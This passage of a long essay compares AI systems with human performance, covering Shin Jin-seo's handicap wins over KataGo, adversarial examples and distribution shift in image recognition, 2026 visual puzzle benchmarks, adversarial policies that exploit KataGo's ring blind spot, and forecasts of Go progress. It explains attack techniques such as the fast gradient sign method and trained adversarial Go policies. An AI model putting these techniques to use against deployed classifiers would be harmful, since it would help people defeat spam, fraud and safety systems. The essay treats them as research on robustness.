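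A different setting may have helped Shin more. In Lantz's *go lives*, the American Go teacher Nate Morse explains that KataGo has a special mode for handicap games, trained on games in which one side searched much more than the other, so that it learned to set problems a weaker opponent is likely to get wrong. Morse believes the organisers had turned this feature down. Without it, KataGo chooses moves as if its opponent were equally strong, which is a poor way to catch up against a weaker player. Shin noticed the effect, telling The Korea Times that the program "doesn't take desperate risks" even when it is behind.

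In the first game, KataGo approached a corner on its second turn in a way Shin had never seen. He played too cautiously and then, in Morse's view, too aggressively. According to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *알파고보다 센 AI 잡은 ‘신’의 한 수…“변칙수 안 나와 다행*, Shin's lead had begun to shrink by move 70 and was gone by move 102. He resigned after 245 moves.

The second game began with a long corner sequence that professionals had studied with AI for years. Shin followed it for more than 50 moves without an error. When it ended, a quarter of the board was settled, which left KataGo less room to complicate the game. Shin had planned to avoid fighting, but in the middle game he cut a large white group in two, and at one point his estimated winning chances fell to 89 per cent. He recovered and won by 4.5 points after nearly five hours. He kept the third game quiet and won by 11.5 points.

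Television viewers saw Shin start each game with a 99 per cent chance of winning, although Chosun Online reports that he had put his own chance of beating KataGo at about 10 per cent. The 99 per cent is the program's estimate for a game continued from that position by two players of KataGo's strength, and a weaker player with the same head start can easily be the underdog. The estimated lead in points is more informative. Shin gave up about 14 of his 18.5 points in the second game and 7 in the third, or roughly 0.1 and 0.06 points per move.

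He gave up some of these points deliberately, in exchange for simpler positions. Morse notes that a loss of only 7 points would have made for a close game even with no handicap beyond the first move and no compensation for White, but he doesn't believe Shin could have played evenly under those conditions. Simplifying is safer for a player with a large lead than for one who starts level and has to gain points.

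Three games are too few to show that Shin is the favourite against KataGo with a two-stone handicap. If his chance of winning each game had been 10 per cent, he would have won at least two games in about one in 36 such matches, so that estimate now looks too low. If it had been 30 per cent, he would have done so in about one in five. Shin said he still couldn't claim to beat KataGo consistently with this handicap.

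Some headlines about the result left out the handicap, including PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* and International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*, although the International Business Times article explained the terms. A reader who saw only the headlines might conclude that people had caught up with Go programs. Shin had called an even game "currently impossible" to win before the match, and afterwards he told Seoul Shinmun that people could not do it even if all of humanity made it their goal. Amateurs had beaten KataGo in even games before 2026, but they did so by exploiting a specific flaw.

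### The gap in handicap stones

An even match only shows which side is stronger. Once one side wins nearly every game, further wins add little information. A handicap then measures the gap better because it shows how large a head start the weaker side needs to have an equal chance of winning.

Estimates of the handicap needed varied widely before the match. According to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *알파고 이후 10년…'인류 최강' 신진서, AI와 '반상의 대결'*, Shin had never lost to AI with three stones and never won with two until he received the offer and began to prepare, so his break-even point was between two and three. The newspaper added that few other professionals could hold out with three stones, and that some had lost with four. The Korea Times mentions analysts who thought six might be necessary.

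These estimates differ partly because they concern different players and time limits. Morse says that FineArt, a Chinese program, wins about 90 per cent of its casual two-stone games against professionals, who have a minute per move. In a set of faster games described in the forum thread *Code Name*, the human players won one of three five-stone games and both six-stone games. According to another thread, *Besu poji besu way to go?*, the professional Nakane Naoyuki won a three-stone game against KataGo. These results are consistent with a gap of about two stones for Shin, given long thinking time and careful preparation, and three or more for most professionals in fast games. KataGo's lead over Shin is thus close to the gap between the lowest and highest professional grades, 1 and 9 *dan*.

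The handicaps also give a rough picture of how fast programs improved. Crazy Stone needed four stones in 2014, and AlphaGo needed none two years later. Over the following ten years, the handicap shifted by only about two more stones, with programs now giving them. The opponents differed in strength, however, and AlphaGo may already have been able to give a stone or more in 2016. The best human players have probably improved since then too. Chosun Online cites an assessment that KataGo could give the AlphaGo of 2016 three stones, yet Shin succeeded with two. This suggests improvement if the assessment is right and that AlphaGo was at least Lee's equal. Park Jung-sang, a professional who commented on the match, told The Korea Times that without ten years of learning from AI, even three stones would have been difficult.

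Slower progress in Go doesn't necessarily mean slower progress in AI research, because no program can play better than perfectly. Morse guesses that a perfect player would gain less than 14 points, or one stone, against KataGo. He infers this from how narrowly the top programs beat each other and how rarely he can find real mistakes in their games. But programs trained in similar ways could share weaknesses, which would keep their games close even if all of them were far from perfect.

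### What professionals learned from the programs

Elo ratings cannot show whether professionals have improved as a group, since they only compare players with each other. A superhuman program provides an outside standard. Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim, Bas van Opheusden and Thomas Griffiths (2023) used one in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, which covers 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. They scored each move by

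decision quality = 100 − (win rate after the program's best move − win rate after the human move)

The score for decision quality is 100 minus the percentage points of winning chance that a move gives up compared with the best move. If the best move leaves a player with a 55 per cent chance of winning and the move played leaves 47 per cent, the score is 92. The researchers also measured how early each game departed from all previous games in their database. Decision quality rose significantly after superhuman programs appeared. New moves became more frequent and were more strongly associated with good decisions than before. The researchers suggest that AI encouraged players to abandon traditional strategies and explore.

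In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, the competitive Go player tuesdaybornwhale accepts the measurements but thinks they mostly reflect memorisation. The study covers only the first 60 moves of a full game, which lasts about 240. Earlier work by a related group had found no improvement after move 60, when most games are decided.

Minkyu Shin and colleagues tested whether players were only repeating memorised moves. If they were, their advantage should have disappeared once a game reached a new position, but it did not. The blogger answers that this test suits chess better than Go, because chess players memorise positions of the whole board, whereas Go players memorise sequences for single corners and combine them. A new whole-board position is therefore a poor sign that a Go player has started to improvise. In one of the blogger's own games, the full position was new by move 7, but both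 players were still using memorised sequences up to move 36.

The blogger also objects to measuring quality by win rates. On an empty board, changing White's compensation by one point moved the program's estimate of White's chance of winning from 44 to 60 per cent. When one side is far ahead, a one-point mistake barely changes the estimate. The measure therefore gives early moves too much weight, though it still allows a fair comparison between openings from different years.

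*How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It compares about 750,000 professional moves from before and after the public release of a strong Go program and finds that players made fewer and smaller errors after the release, with the largest gains early in the game and among younger players. It is thus well established that professionals play better openings, but much less certain that they also understand the middle game better. None of these studies can separate the influence of AI from other changes in professional Go during the same period.

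Shin said before his match that AI had greatly improved openings and endgames but that the middle game still decides the result. He had memorised the corner sequence in his second game, which was valuable because it took a quarter of the board out of play. He won the fight that followed without memorised moves. He told Seoul Shinmun that most top players know the program's preferred moves by heart and that those who can turn them into their own style get the best results.

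### Lee Sedol's retirement and reflections

Lee retired in November 2019, aged 36. He said that he could not be the best even if he became the top human player, because AI was "an entity that cannot be defeated". A month later, he played a farewell match against HanDol, a Korean program. The handicap changed with the results, as users of a Go forum noted in *Lee Sedol v HanDol*. Lee won the first game with a two-stone advantage, lost the second on even terms and lost the third with two stones again.

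Asia Business Daily's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall* reports an interview that Lee gave to Google Korea in March 2024. He compared playing AlphaGo to hitting a tennis ball against a wall, a comparison similar to one Fan had made eight years before. He said the program had no sense of rhythm and played so well that he felt alienated. He also compared learning Go from AI to looking at an answer sheet. Lee was more positive on Google's blog that year, where he wrote that students can now learn far more from games played by AI and that Go became more popular in Korea after his match.

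Go did not stay popular everywhere. Shin said in 2026 that many Korean tournaments had disappeared and that only four or five players were keeping the country competitive internationally, though he did not blame AI for this. Morse thinks AI has mainly harmed weaker players, who now trust the program's choice without asking why it is good, and online games, where cheating with AI is common. He thinks AI has helped strong players outside East Asia, who can test an idea on KataGo at home instead of travelling to Korea or China to ask a professional.

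## Tests designed to make the winning systems fail

An ImageNet error rate and a Go match score are averages that measure how often a system succeeds on the photographs its testers collected, or against opponents who were trying to play well. Researchers have also tested the winning systems under less favorable conditions. Some used photographs that differ from the training data, a difference known as distribution shift. Others carried out adversarial attacks, searching for an input or a way of playing that makes one particular system fail.

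### Average and worst case

An average error rate weights each mistake by how often its input turns up:

average error = Σ (frequency of input x) × (1 if the system gets x wrong, otherwise 0)

A mistake on a rare input hardly affects a system's average performance. Suppose a Go program misjudges one in a million of the positions that arise in ordinary play. AlphaGo Master's 60 online wins, at 150 moves a game, contained about 9,000 positions, so the chance of meeting even one misjudged position in the whole series would be below 1 per cent. An opponent who knew how to steer the game towards such a position could reach it every time. The 60 wins, though genuine, don't show how the program would do against that opponent.

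### Small changes that flip a label

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that they could make a neural network misclassify a photograph by changing its pixels very slightly. On ImageNet, people could not see the difference. An altered picture often fooled other networks too, including ones with a different design or different training images, so an attacker does not necessarily need access to the system under attack.

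Many researchers first blamed the complicated, non-linear shape of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued for the opposite cause. Networks built from rectifiers behave almost linearly over small distances, and in a linear system with many inputs, tiny changes add up. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, changes the picture x by

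η = ε × sign(slope of the loss with respect to x)

The attack raises the loss by adjusting the image's pixels, much as training lowers it by adjusting the network's weights. It moves every pixel value up or down by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction increases the loss.

For example, a single unit might add up 150,528 pixel values, the number AlexNet takes in, each multiplied by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. A total above zero means "cat". One photograph has a total of 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88 per cent. The attacker sets ε at 0.007 and moves each value against the sign of its weight. Each change lowers the total by only 0.00007, but together they lower it by 10.5. The new total is −8.5, and the probability of "cat" falls to 0.02 per cent. If the attacker had chosen the directions at random, most of the changes would have cancelled out and the total would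 typically have moved by about 0.03. This is why a network can classify a grainy photograph correctly and still fail on one with a much fainter but carefully chosen pattern.

Goodfellow and colleagues used the same ε of 0.007 on GoogLeNet, the network that Karpathy had narrowly beaten. This ε corresponds to the smallest step in brightness that an ordinary image file can store. GoogLeNet correctly identified a panda in the original picture but classified the altered version as a gibbon with 99 per cent confidence. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey of such methods, reports that the gradient sign attack produces top-1 error rates of around 63 to 69 per cent on ImageNet. People would make almost the same errors on faintly altered photographs as on the originals, so the comparison between people and networks on ImageNet holds only for unaltered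 pictures.

The obvious defence is to train on attacked pictures as well as normal ones. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using a much larger ε of 0.25, which still leaves the digits easy to read. The training cut the error rate under attack from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Training on random noise of the same size left it at 86 to 90 per cent, as the linear explanation predicts. But when the defended network was wrong, its average confidence was still 81 per cent. The test also used the same attack method as the training, so the defence could still fail against an attacker who adapts to it.

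### New photographs of the same things

A milder test is whether networks do as well on new photographs that were not chosen to fool them. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet set than on the original.

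The networks ranked almost the same on the new test as on the old one, and each point gained on the old test went with more than one point on the new one. This was evidence against the explanation that years of competition had tuned networks to the old test images, since the newest networks should then have lost the most accuracy and some older ones should have overtaken them. The ImageNet scores therefore recorded real progress, although they overstated how accurate networks were at any given time.

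Researchers disagree about how much lower the scores are. In 2020 Logan Engstrom and colleagues attributed much of the fall to the way Recht and colleagues had selected their pictures. Recht's team tried to match the old set by how often crowd workers confirmed a picture's label. A few votes give only a noisy estimate of this, so some ambiguous pictures got in by chance and made the new set harder than intended. Shankar and colleagues' experiment is evidence against this explanation, because their five trained labellers did equally well on the old and new photographs, so any extra difficulty was mainly for networks.

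ObjectNet, which Andrei Barbu and colleagues published in 2019, departs further from ImageNet. Crowd workers photographed household objects in their own homes, following instructions for the background, the camera angle and the object's rotation. A chair might be lying on its side, or a hammer on a bed. Networks trained on ImageNet lost far more accuracy on ObjectNet than on the rebuilt test. Internet photographs usually show chairs upright and in rooms, and a network can rely on this pattern without losing accuracy on a test set drawn from the same source.

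Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested one such shortcut in 2018 using pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. People nearly always answered "cat", while networks trained on ImageNet mostly classified the pictures by texture. Shape and texture match in ordinary photographs, so an ImageNet score cannot show which one a network is using. The researchers then trained a network on images whose original textures they had replaced with those of random paintings. This network relied much more on shape and handled several kinds of image distortion better, so the preference for texture came largely from the training data and was not a fixed property of convolutional networks.

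More varied data also helped on a larger scale. CLIP, an OpenAI model from 2021, learned from hundreds of millions of pictures and captions from the web. It matched an ImageNet-trained ResNet on ImageNet without training on ImageNet's labelled photographs, and it lost much less accuracy on ObjectNet and on drawings. This is strong evidence that deep learning can get past the failures of 2018 and 2019. It is weaker evidence that CLIP handles unfamiliar pictures well, because a collection of that size contains many drawings and oddly placed objects, so CLIP had already seen pictures like these in training. CLIP also had a new weakness. When OpenAI researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, the model classified the apple as an iPod.

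### Puzzles for children and adults in 2026

By 2026 the leading systems were general models that give written answers to questions about pictures. To show these models' limits, testers turned to tasks that need almost no knowledge. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 388 puzzles of the kind found in books for children under 12. The solver might have to follow a tangled line to its end, find the one figure that differs, or count the blocks in a stack. In January 2026 the best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, got 49.7 per cent right and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 34.4 per cent, while sixteen adults averaged 94.1 per cent.

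The human baseline is better than Karpathy's in one respect, because sixteen people each completed the whole test. All of them had at least a bachelor's degree, so they don't represent adults in general. The comparison with children, which gave the test its name, is weaker. Twenty children in each of four age groups, all from one school, had 45 minutes for 20 of the puzzles. Gemini finished about 20 points, or four puzzles, behind the six-year-olds. Most of the other models scored below the average three-year-old on these 20 puzzles, but Gemini consistently scored above that level. Gemini's result is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that the best models consistently fail at tasks three-year-olds find effortless.

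Chen and colleagues think the models fail because they translate pictures into words too early. In one puzzle, three crossing lines connect a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three bins. Gemini described each line's route in sentences, switched lines at a crossing and mixed up two of the bins. The models did better when a rule was easy to put into words. The best model scored 70 per cent on rotating patterns, but none scored above 20.5 per cent on counting blocks, which the adults did without error.

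Six months later, most of the gap had disappeared, at least for models with tools. *Kimi K3* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI's announcement of its new model, reports BabyVision scores of 90.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 88.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.7 for Kimi K3 itself. These models could write and run Python programs, for example to enlarge part of a picture or trace a line pixel by pixel. The January models had to answer without tools, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better vision. The puzzles had also been public for half a year, and developers may have trained their models on similar ones. Moonshot AI ran the comparison itself, and some of its staff had helped to create BabyVision, but its own model did not come first.

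A newer test suggests that the underlying weakness remained. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, July 2026) introduced ActiveVision, which has 17 types of task that require counting scattered items, following a path, or comparing shapes in different parts of a picture. A program draws each puzzle from random positions and curves, so that no short description can capture everything needed for the answer. An image generator then turns the diagram into a realistic scene, such as a tangle of ropes on driftwood. The next table compares the two tests.

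| Test | People | Best model without tools | Best system with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyVision, January 2026 | 94.1% | 49.7% (Gemini 3 Pro Preview) | – |
| BabyVision, July 2026 | – | – | 90.5% (Claude Fable 5) |
| ActiveVision, July 2026 | 96.1% | 10.6% (GPT-5.5) | 50.6% (a coding agent) |

ActiveVision has only 85 puzzles, five of each type. GPT-5.5 solved nine and Claude Fable 5 solved three, a difference that could easily be luck. The gap between the models and the three human participants is too large to be luck, since the weakest participant solved 80. An image generator might have altered some of the puzzles while redrawing them, but people would then have missed the intended answers too. A count that is off by one earns no credit, but the same rule applied to the people.

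Letting models write code helped less here than on BabyVision. The three coding agents Zhang and colleagues tested solved between 24.7 and 50.6 per cent of the problems. Programs that work on clean diagrams often fail on realistic textures. The agents frequently did not notice these failures, because checking a program's output requires looking carefully at the picture again.

The makers of a test like this look for tasks that current models fail, so a low score at publication partly reflects that choice. A low score shows that the weakness exists, but not that it is common in everyday use. How quickly models then improve is more informative, and on BabyVision they improved quickly. GPT-5.5 scored 83.6 per cent on it with Python in Moonshot's table. But no coding agent got much more than half of ActiveVision right, and that test should have been easier if the gains on BabyVision had come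 from a general improvement in looking at pictures. Models had apparently learned to solve many particular kinds of puzzle faster than they had acquired the skill the puzzles were meant to measure.

### The opponent that beat KataGo

Go programs should be harder to attack than vision systems. Self-play already trains a program against an opponent trying to beat it, the attacker can only place stones or pass, and the best programs are far stronger than any person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) targets KataGo for this reason.

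The researchers trained a second program, the attacker, by a variant of the method behind AlphaGo Zero. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo, which could not learn from its losses, rather than against itself. It learned only from its own moves. When its search reached a position where it was KataGo's turn, it used KataGo's network to predict the move. It could query that network on any position but could not read its weights. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo that did not search, then against stronger ones as it started to win.

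The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead under the strict scoring rules used for computer games, although a human player would have considered KataGo the clear winner. These wins are weak evidence about skill at Go, and forbidding premature passes stopped the attack completely. Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the corrected program. This took the equivalent of one GPU running for about 2,200 days, roughly 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

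The new attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best people. With 10 million simulations, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. The attacker plays Go badly and loses to amateurs, even though a win rate of 97.3 per cent corresponds to an Elo lead of more than 600 points, which would make it by far the strongest player in the world. KataGo's rating cannot predict its results against this opponent because Elo ratings assume that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will beat C, which is not true here.

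### The blind spot for rings of stones

In Go, a surrounded group survives if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. Without them, it must capture some of the stones around it, connect to a safe group or escape. The attacker makes a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a large ring of stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring with a simple move but plays elsewhere until the attacker captures all of it, which usually decides the game.

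KataGo's value network rates the ring as safe. For most of such a game, it puts KataGo's chance of winning above 99 per cent, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. More search helps only a little because the search uses the same network to judge the positions it reaches. Unless the search reaches the capture itself, the network rates every line of play as safe.

Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal signals for two positions that differed by a single stone, so that a ring was complete in one and open in the other. The signals were similar up to the 25th layer, then diverged strongly in a few channels of the next layer. KataGo's developer has suggested a plausible but unproven explanation, which is that the network may judge whether a group is alive by a local rule that passes information from stone to stone and does not carry over to larger groups.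 On a ring, that information could travel back to where it started, making the group seem to have more support than it does.

Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, both of which are also superhuman. These rates are low, but the attacker loses to amateurs and would be expected to win almost none of these games. It was also predicting its opponents' replies with a network other than their own. In separate work from 2022, Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker that won 65 per cent of games against a copy of AlphaZero running 800 simulations per move.

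People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on Wang's team, studied the attacker's games and then, without computer assistance, won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on the KGS server. He won one of them after giving the program nine handicap stones. A professional who received nine stones would beat any opponent practically every time, so ordinary strength cannot explain this win. Other players have since beaten Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai in the same way. Shin Jin-seo's handicap wins in July 2026 did not depend on this trick.

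### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions with a ring of stones under attack. Within months, the original attacker could hardly win. When Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the repaired program, its win rate rose back to 47 per cent at 4,096 simulations per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence at later stages and added two of their own. For the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker against KataGo and training KataGo against that attacker. For the second, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. This should have removed the blind spot if the local processing of convolutional networks caused it.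 They trained the new program from scratch by self-play, and with enough search it beat professionals in two games out of three.

The table shows how the attackers did against each defence. Several attacks work well only when the defender searches little. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues estimate that a recent KataGo network reaches superhuman level at about 64 simulations per move.

| Defence | Attacker | Defender's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
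|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Ring positions in training, version of December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, version of May 2024 | Attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same | New attacker | 512 | 81% |
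| Same | New attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

All three defences failed. The nine-round defence, using 4,096 simulations, withstood the new attacker, which had used less than 5 per cent as much computation as the defender. But it lost 42 per cent of its games to the attacker from the final round, which had used 26 per cent, even with sixteen times as much search. The vision transformer's failure is evidence against convolution as the cause of the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining explanation. A program that plays only copies of itself may never encounter the positions that would expose a shared mistake. The researchers do not rule out a problem with deep learning in general, or the possibility that a much deeper transformer would do better.

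The new gift attack induces KataGo to give up two stones for nothing, in a situation where it can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. KataGo's input includes the forbidden moves, so it had the information it needed to avoid this loss.

As in the MNIST experiment, training against a known attack takes little computation and works well against that attack. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. But this training did not help the program against slightly different rings, which a human player finds no harder to handle than the original. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added the gift positions and more ring positions to the training games, but an attack using the larger ring beat the version released that May.

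### Two readings of the failures

Some people conclude that the claim of superhuman play was wrong, or true only on average. They argue that anyone who understands Go should see that a surrounded ring of stones is in danger, as amateurs do. In their view, a program that misses this has learned many patterns that usually coincide with good play, much as the networks in Geirhos's experiment learned textures that usually coincide with cats. If they are right, each repair will fix only a particular weakness, researchers will find more attacks, programs trained in the same way will share weaknesses, and people will be able to exploit those weaknesses without a computer once someone has explained them. The published results so far agree with all four predictions.

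Others reply that the comparison is unfair to the program. Nobody has been able to search for a human champion's weaknesses by playing millions of games against him while preventing him from learning from them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that KataGo was bound to have weaknesses, since perfect play is out of reach in a game as complex as Go. Players, many of them professionals, had used KataGo since 2019, and apparently nobody had exploited this weakness before a program found it. People also have weaknesses that nearly everyone shares, such as susceptibility to optical illusions. In experiments that Veerabadran and colleagues published in 2023, slight changes made to pictures to fool neural networks also biased people's judgements of what the pictures resembled, though they affected people far less.

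On this second view, an equally thorough search would find similar weaknesses in professionals. Attacks should also take steadily more computation as programs train against more of them, and a program that kept learning between games should recover from a new trick about as quickly as a person. The first prediction can't be tested, because nobody can run such a search on professionals. The second has some support, because attackers needed more computation for each win against the repaired versions of KataGo. The third fits the evidence worst. A beginner who hears about the ring attack can defend against it and its variants in the next game, whereas KataGo needed a large number of examples and still lost to the variants.

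The two readings agree that KataGo is still superhuman at Go, under the definition used here, when its opponent tries to win by good moves. They disagree about what to expect when the opponent or the conditions change. The answer depends partly on who uses the system. Players who analyse their games with KataGo lose very little through its blind spot, because hardly anyone builds such rings by accident. But a spam filter or fraud detector faces people who profit from finding its mistakes and can keep trying until they succeed, so its average accuracy on past cases is a poor guide to how well it will work against them.

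## Forecasts, trend lines and computing power

A program can have exploitable weaknesses and still arrive much earlier than people expected. Judging whether the famous results came early requires knowing what people had forecast and how fast programs had been improving. Go has the best records of both.

### Predictions about Go before 2016

The World Economic Forum's *Have we hit a major artificial intelligence milestone?* (2016) gives the usual version of the claim, that experts had predicted programs would need another decade to beat professional players. One of these experts was Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone. In spring 2014, just after his program beat a professional with a four-stone handicap, a Wired reporter asked him when a machine would win without one. In the extracts reprinted in *The Mystery of Go* (2014), Coulom answers "I think maybe ten years" and adds that he does not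 like to make predictions. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui without a handicap about a year and a half later.

Wei, in *Notch one more for computers*, recalls a 1997 New York Times article that gave computers little chance of beating people at Go for a hundred years. In 2007 Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, expected it to take about ten years. His date was almost exactly right, but he wanted to use the kind of search that had worked in chess and thought Monte Carlo methods would play no significant role, whereas AlphaGo relied on Monte Carlo tree search.

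Brundage reports that in 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in Go programs' performance and predicted superhuman play in four years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that programs were gaining about one amateur *dan* a year and at that rate might beat the world champion in about a decade. At a conference in 2015, Brundage asked Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of poker, how long it would take. Bowling said five years at most.

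| Year | Forecaster | Basis | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | New York Times | Opinion | 2097 or later |
| 2007 | Hsu | Judgement about search methods | About 2017 |
| 2011 | Yamashita | Trend in playing strength | 2015 |
| 2014 | Coulom | Opinion | About 2024 |
| 2014 | Bostrom | Trend in playing strength | About 2024 |
| 2015 | Bowling | Judgement | 2020 at the latest |

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 and Ke Jie in May 2017. Coulom's and Bostrom's forecasts were seven or eight years too late, while Yamashita's was only one or two years too early. But these are just the forecasts that people remembered or looked up afterwards. Brundage knew of no rigorous effort to ask experts about Go and suspected that the claims of surprise rested on a convenient selection of forecasts. The accurate forecasts may have been selected in the same way, since a 2011 extrapolation that missed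 by fifteen years would probably have been forgotten.

Some specialists avoided giving a date. In *Go-bot, Go* (July 2014), Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto wrote that progress had slowed over the previous few years but that programs would "eventually" match the best human players. They expected this to come from refining random playouts with a little knowledge of the game, and did not discuss neural networks.

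Neural networks changed the outlook within months. In December 2014 Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey presented a network that won 86 per cent of its games against GNU Go without any search, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. That month MIT Technology Review ran a headline saying that neural networks looked set to beat the best human players. Anyone who still quoted Coulom's answer in January 2016 was therefore using a forecast made before the decisive method appeared.

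Public forecasting sites offer a less selective record, but it starts late. On Metaculus, where anyone can submit probabilities, a user named Adrian (2015) opened a question about Go on 22 December 2015, five weeks before DeepMind announced the Fan Hui result. The forecasts rose steeply after the announcement, so the result surprised people. However, the question covered only 2016, and someone who doubted that programs would win within a year might still have expected them to win within three.

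Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) drew 571 forecasters between 2 February and 12 March. The day before the match, the estimated chance of an AlphaGo win was about 65 per cent. The final estimate of 98 per cent is not a real forecast, because AlphaGo was already leading by two games when the question closed.

### How fast Go programs were improving

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (MIRI 2013) is the most useful record of progress in computer Go from before AlphaGo. Katja Grace compiled it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, which released it in August 2013. It draws on several independent series. In the Ing Challenge, the best program of the year played strong teenagers who gave it a handicap. Until the challenge ended in 2000, the handicap that programs needed fell by slightly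 less than one stone a year, but unevenly. It dropped from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year and did not fall in another three. On the KGS server, the rating of the program Zen rose by close to one *dan* a year between 2009 and 2013.

To extend such a trend to the best human players, a forecaster has to decide how much stronger those players are than the programs. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, from computer-go.info, uses a simple conversion. It counts each professional grade as a third of a stone, treats a 9-*dan* professional as equal to a hypothetical 9-*dan* amateur, and values a four-stone handicap at three and a half stones.

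On this scale, Crazy Stone's win with a four-stone handicap in March 2014 puts it at about 5.5 *dan*, three and a half grades below a 9-*dan* professional. At one grade a year, programs would have reached that level in September 2017, four months after AlphaGo beat Ke Jie. The very best players are stronger than an ordinary 9-*dan*, so on this trend programs would have beaten them perhaps a year later.

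The projected date depends on the period used to measure progress. At the end of 1997, the program Handtalk won two out of three games against 6-*dan* players who gave it an eleven-stone handicap, which corresponds to about 6 *kyu*. Crazy Stone's 5.5 *dan*, a little over 16 years later, was 10.5 grades higher, a gain of 0.65 grades a year. At this slower rate, programs would have needed until 2019 to reach the level of a 9-*dan* player. Bostrom's estimate of a decade implies a gap of about ten grades, the result of counting every professional grade as a full step. That may be why he arrived at a later date from much the same rate of progress.

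Extrapolating the trend gives a date between about 2017 and 2020, so AlphaGo was somewhat early, but not by a decade. But the records are rough. According to computer-go.info, the human players' grades come from rating systems that differ considerably, and the programs ran on anything from a two-core laptop to AlphaGo's large cluster.

Image recognition had no comparable trend towards a human score, because nobody had measured one before 2014. Grace quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who said in 2012 that the best software for most vision and language tasks levelled off "considerably below human abilities" and then improved extremely slowly. He allowed for important exceptions and told a correspondent that Geoffrey Hinton's recent success had been startling. By 2015, networks had passed Karpathy's score on ImageNet, which is at least one such exception. AlexNet's makers had already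 expected further gains, so the researchers closest to deep learning were more optimistic than an experienced observer of the whole field.

### The dispute over AlphaGo's place on the trend

On 27 January 2016, the day DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that the result was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, has long argued that AI could surpass human abilities suddenly. He took the result as a sign that current algorithms were reaching foundational aspects of human intelligence, and as evidence against the view that capabilities always follow a smooth curve. He attributed the ten-year figure to DeepMind's paper, but Silver and colleagues had written only that the feat was previously thought to be "at least a decade away", which describes people's opinions rather than the measured trend.

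Brundage argued six weeks later that AlphaGo's lead over earlier programs was partly a difference in resources, and he proposed three adjustments.

The largest version of AlphaGo that DeepMind tested used 1,920 processors and 280 GPUs. Brundage found hardly any earlier Go program with more than about 36 processors, and most used no GPUs. With 48 processors and a single GPU, AlphaGo had an Elo rating of around 2,200, about 270 points above Crazy Stone, a gap of little more than one amateur rank. Extra hardware raised its rating the rest of the way to over 3,000.

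DeepMind also put far more people on the problem. AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20, including some of the leading specialists in computer Go, whereas most other programs came from individuals, pairs or small university groups. Even so, Facebook's program, with only one or two developers, had improved by two to three *dan* within a few months. The third adjustment is for AlphaGo's large collection of games from KGS. He concluded that AlphaGo might have been a few years ahead of the reported trend, but not obviously ahead of a trend that allowed for such a large effort.

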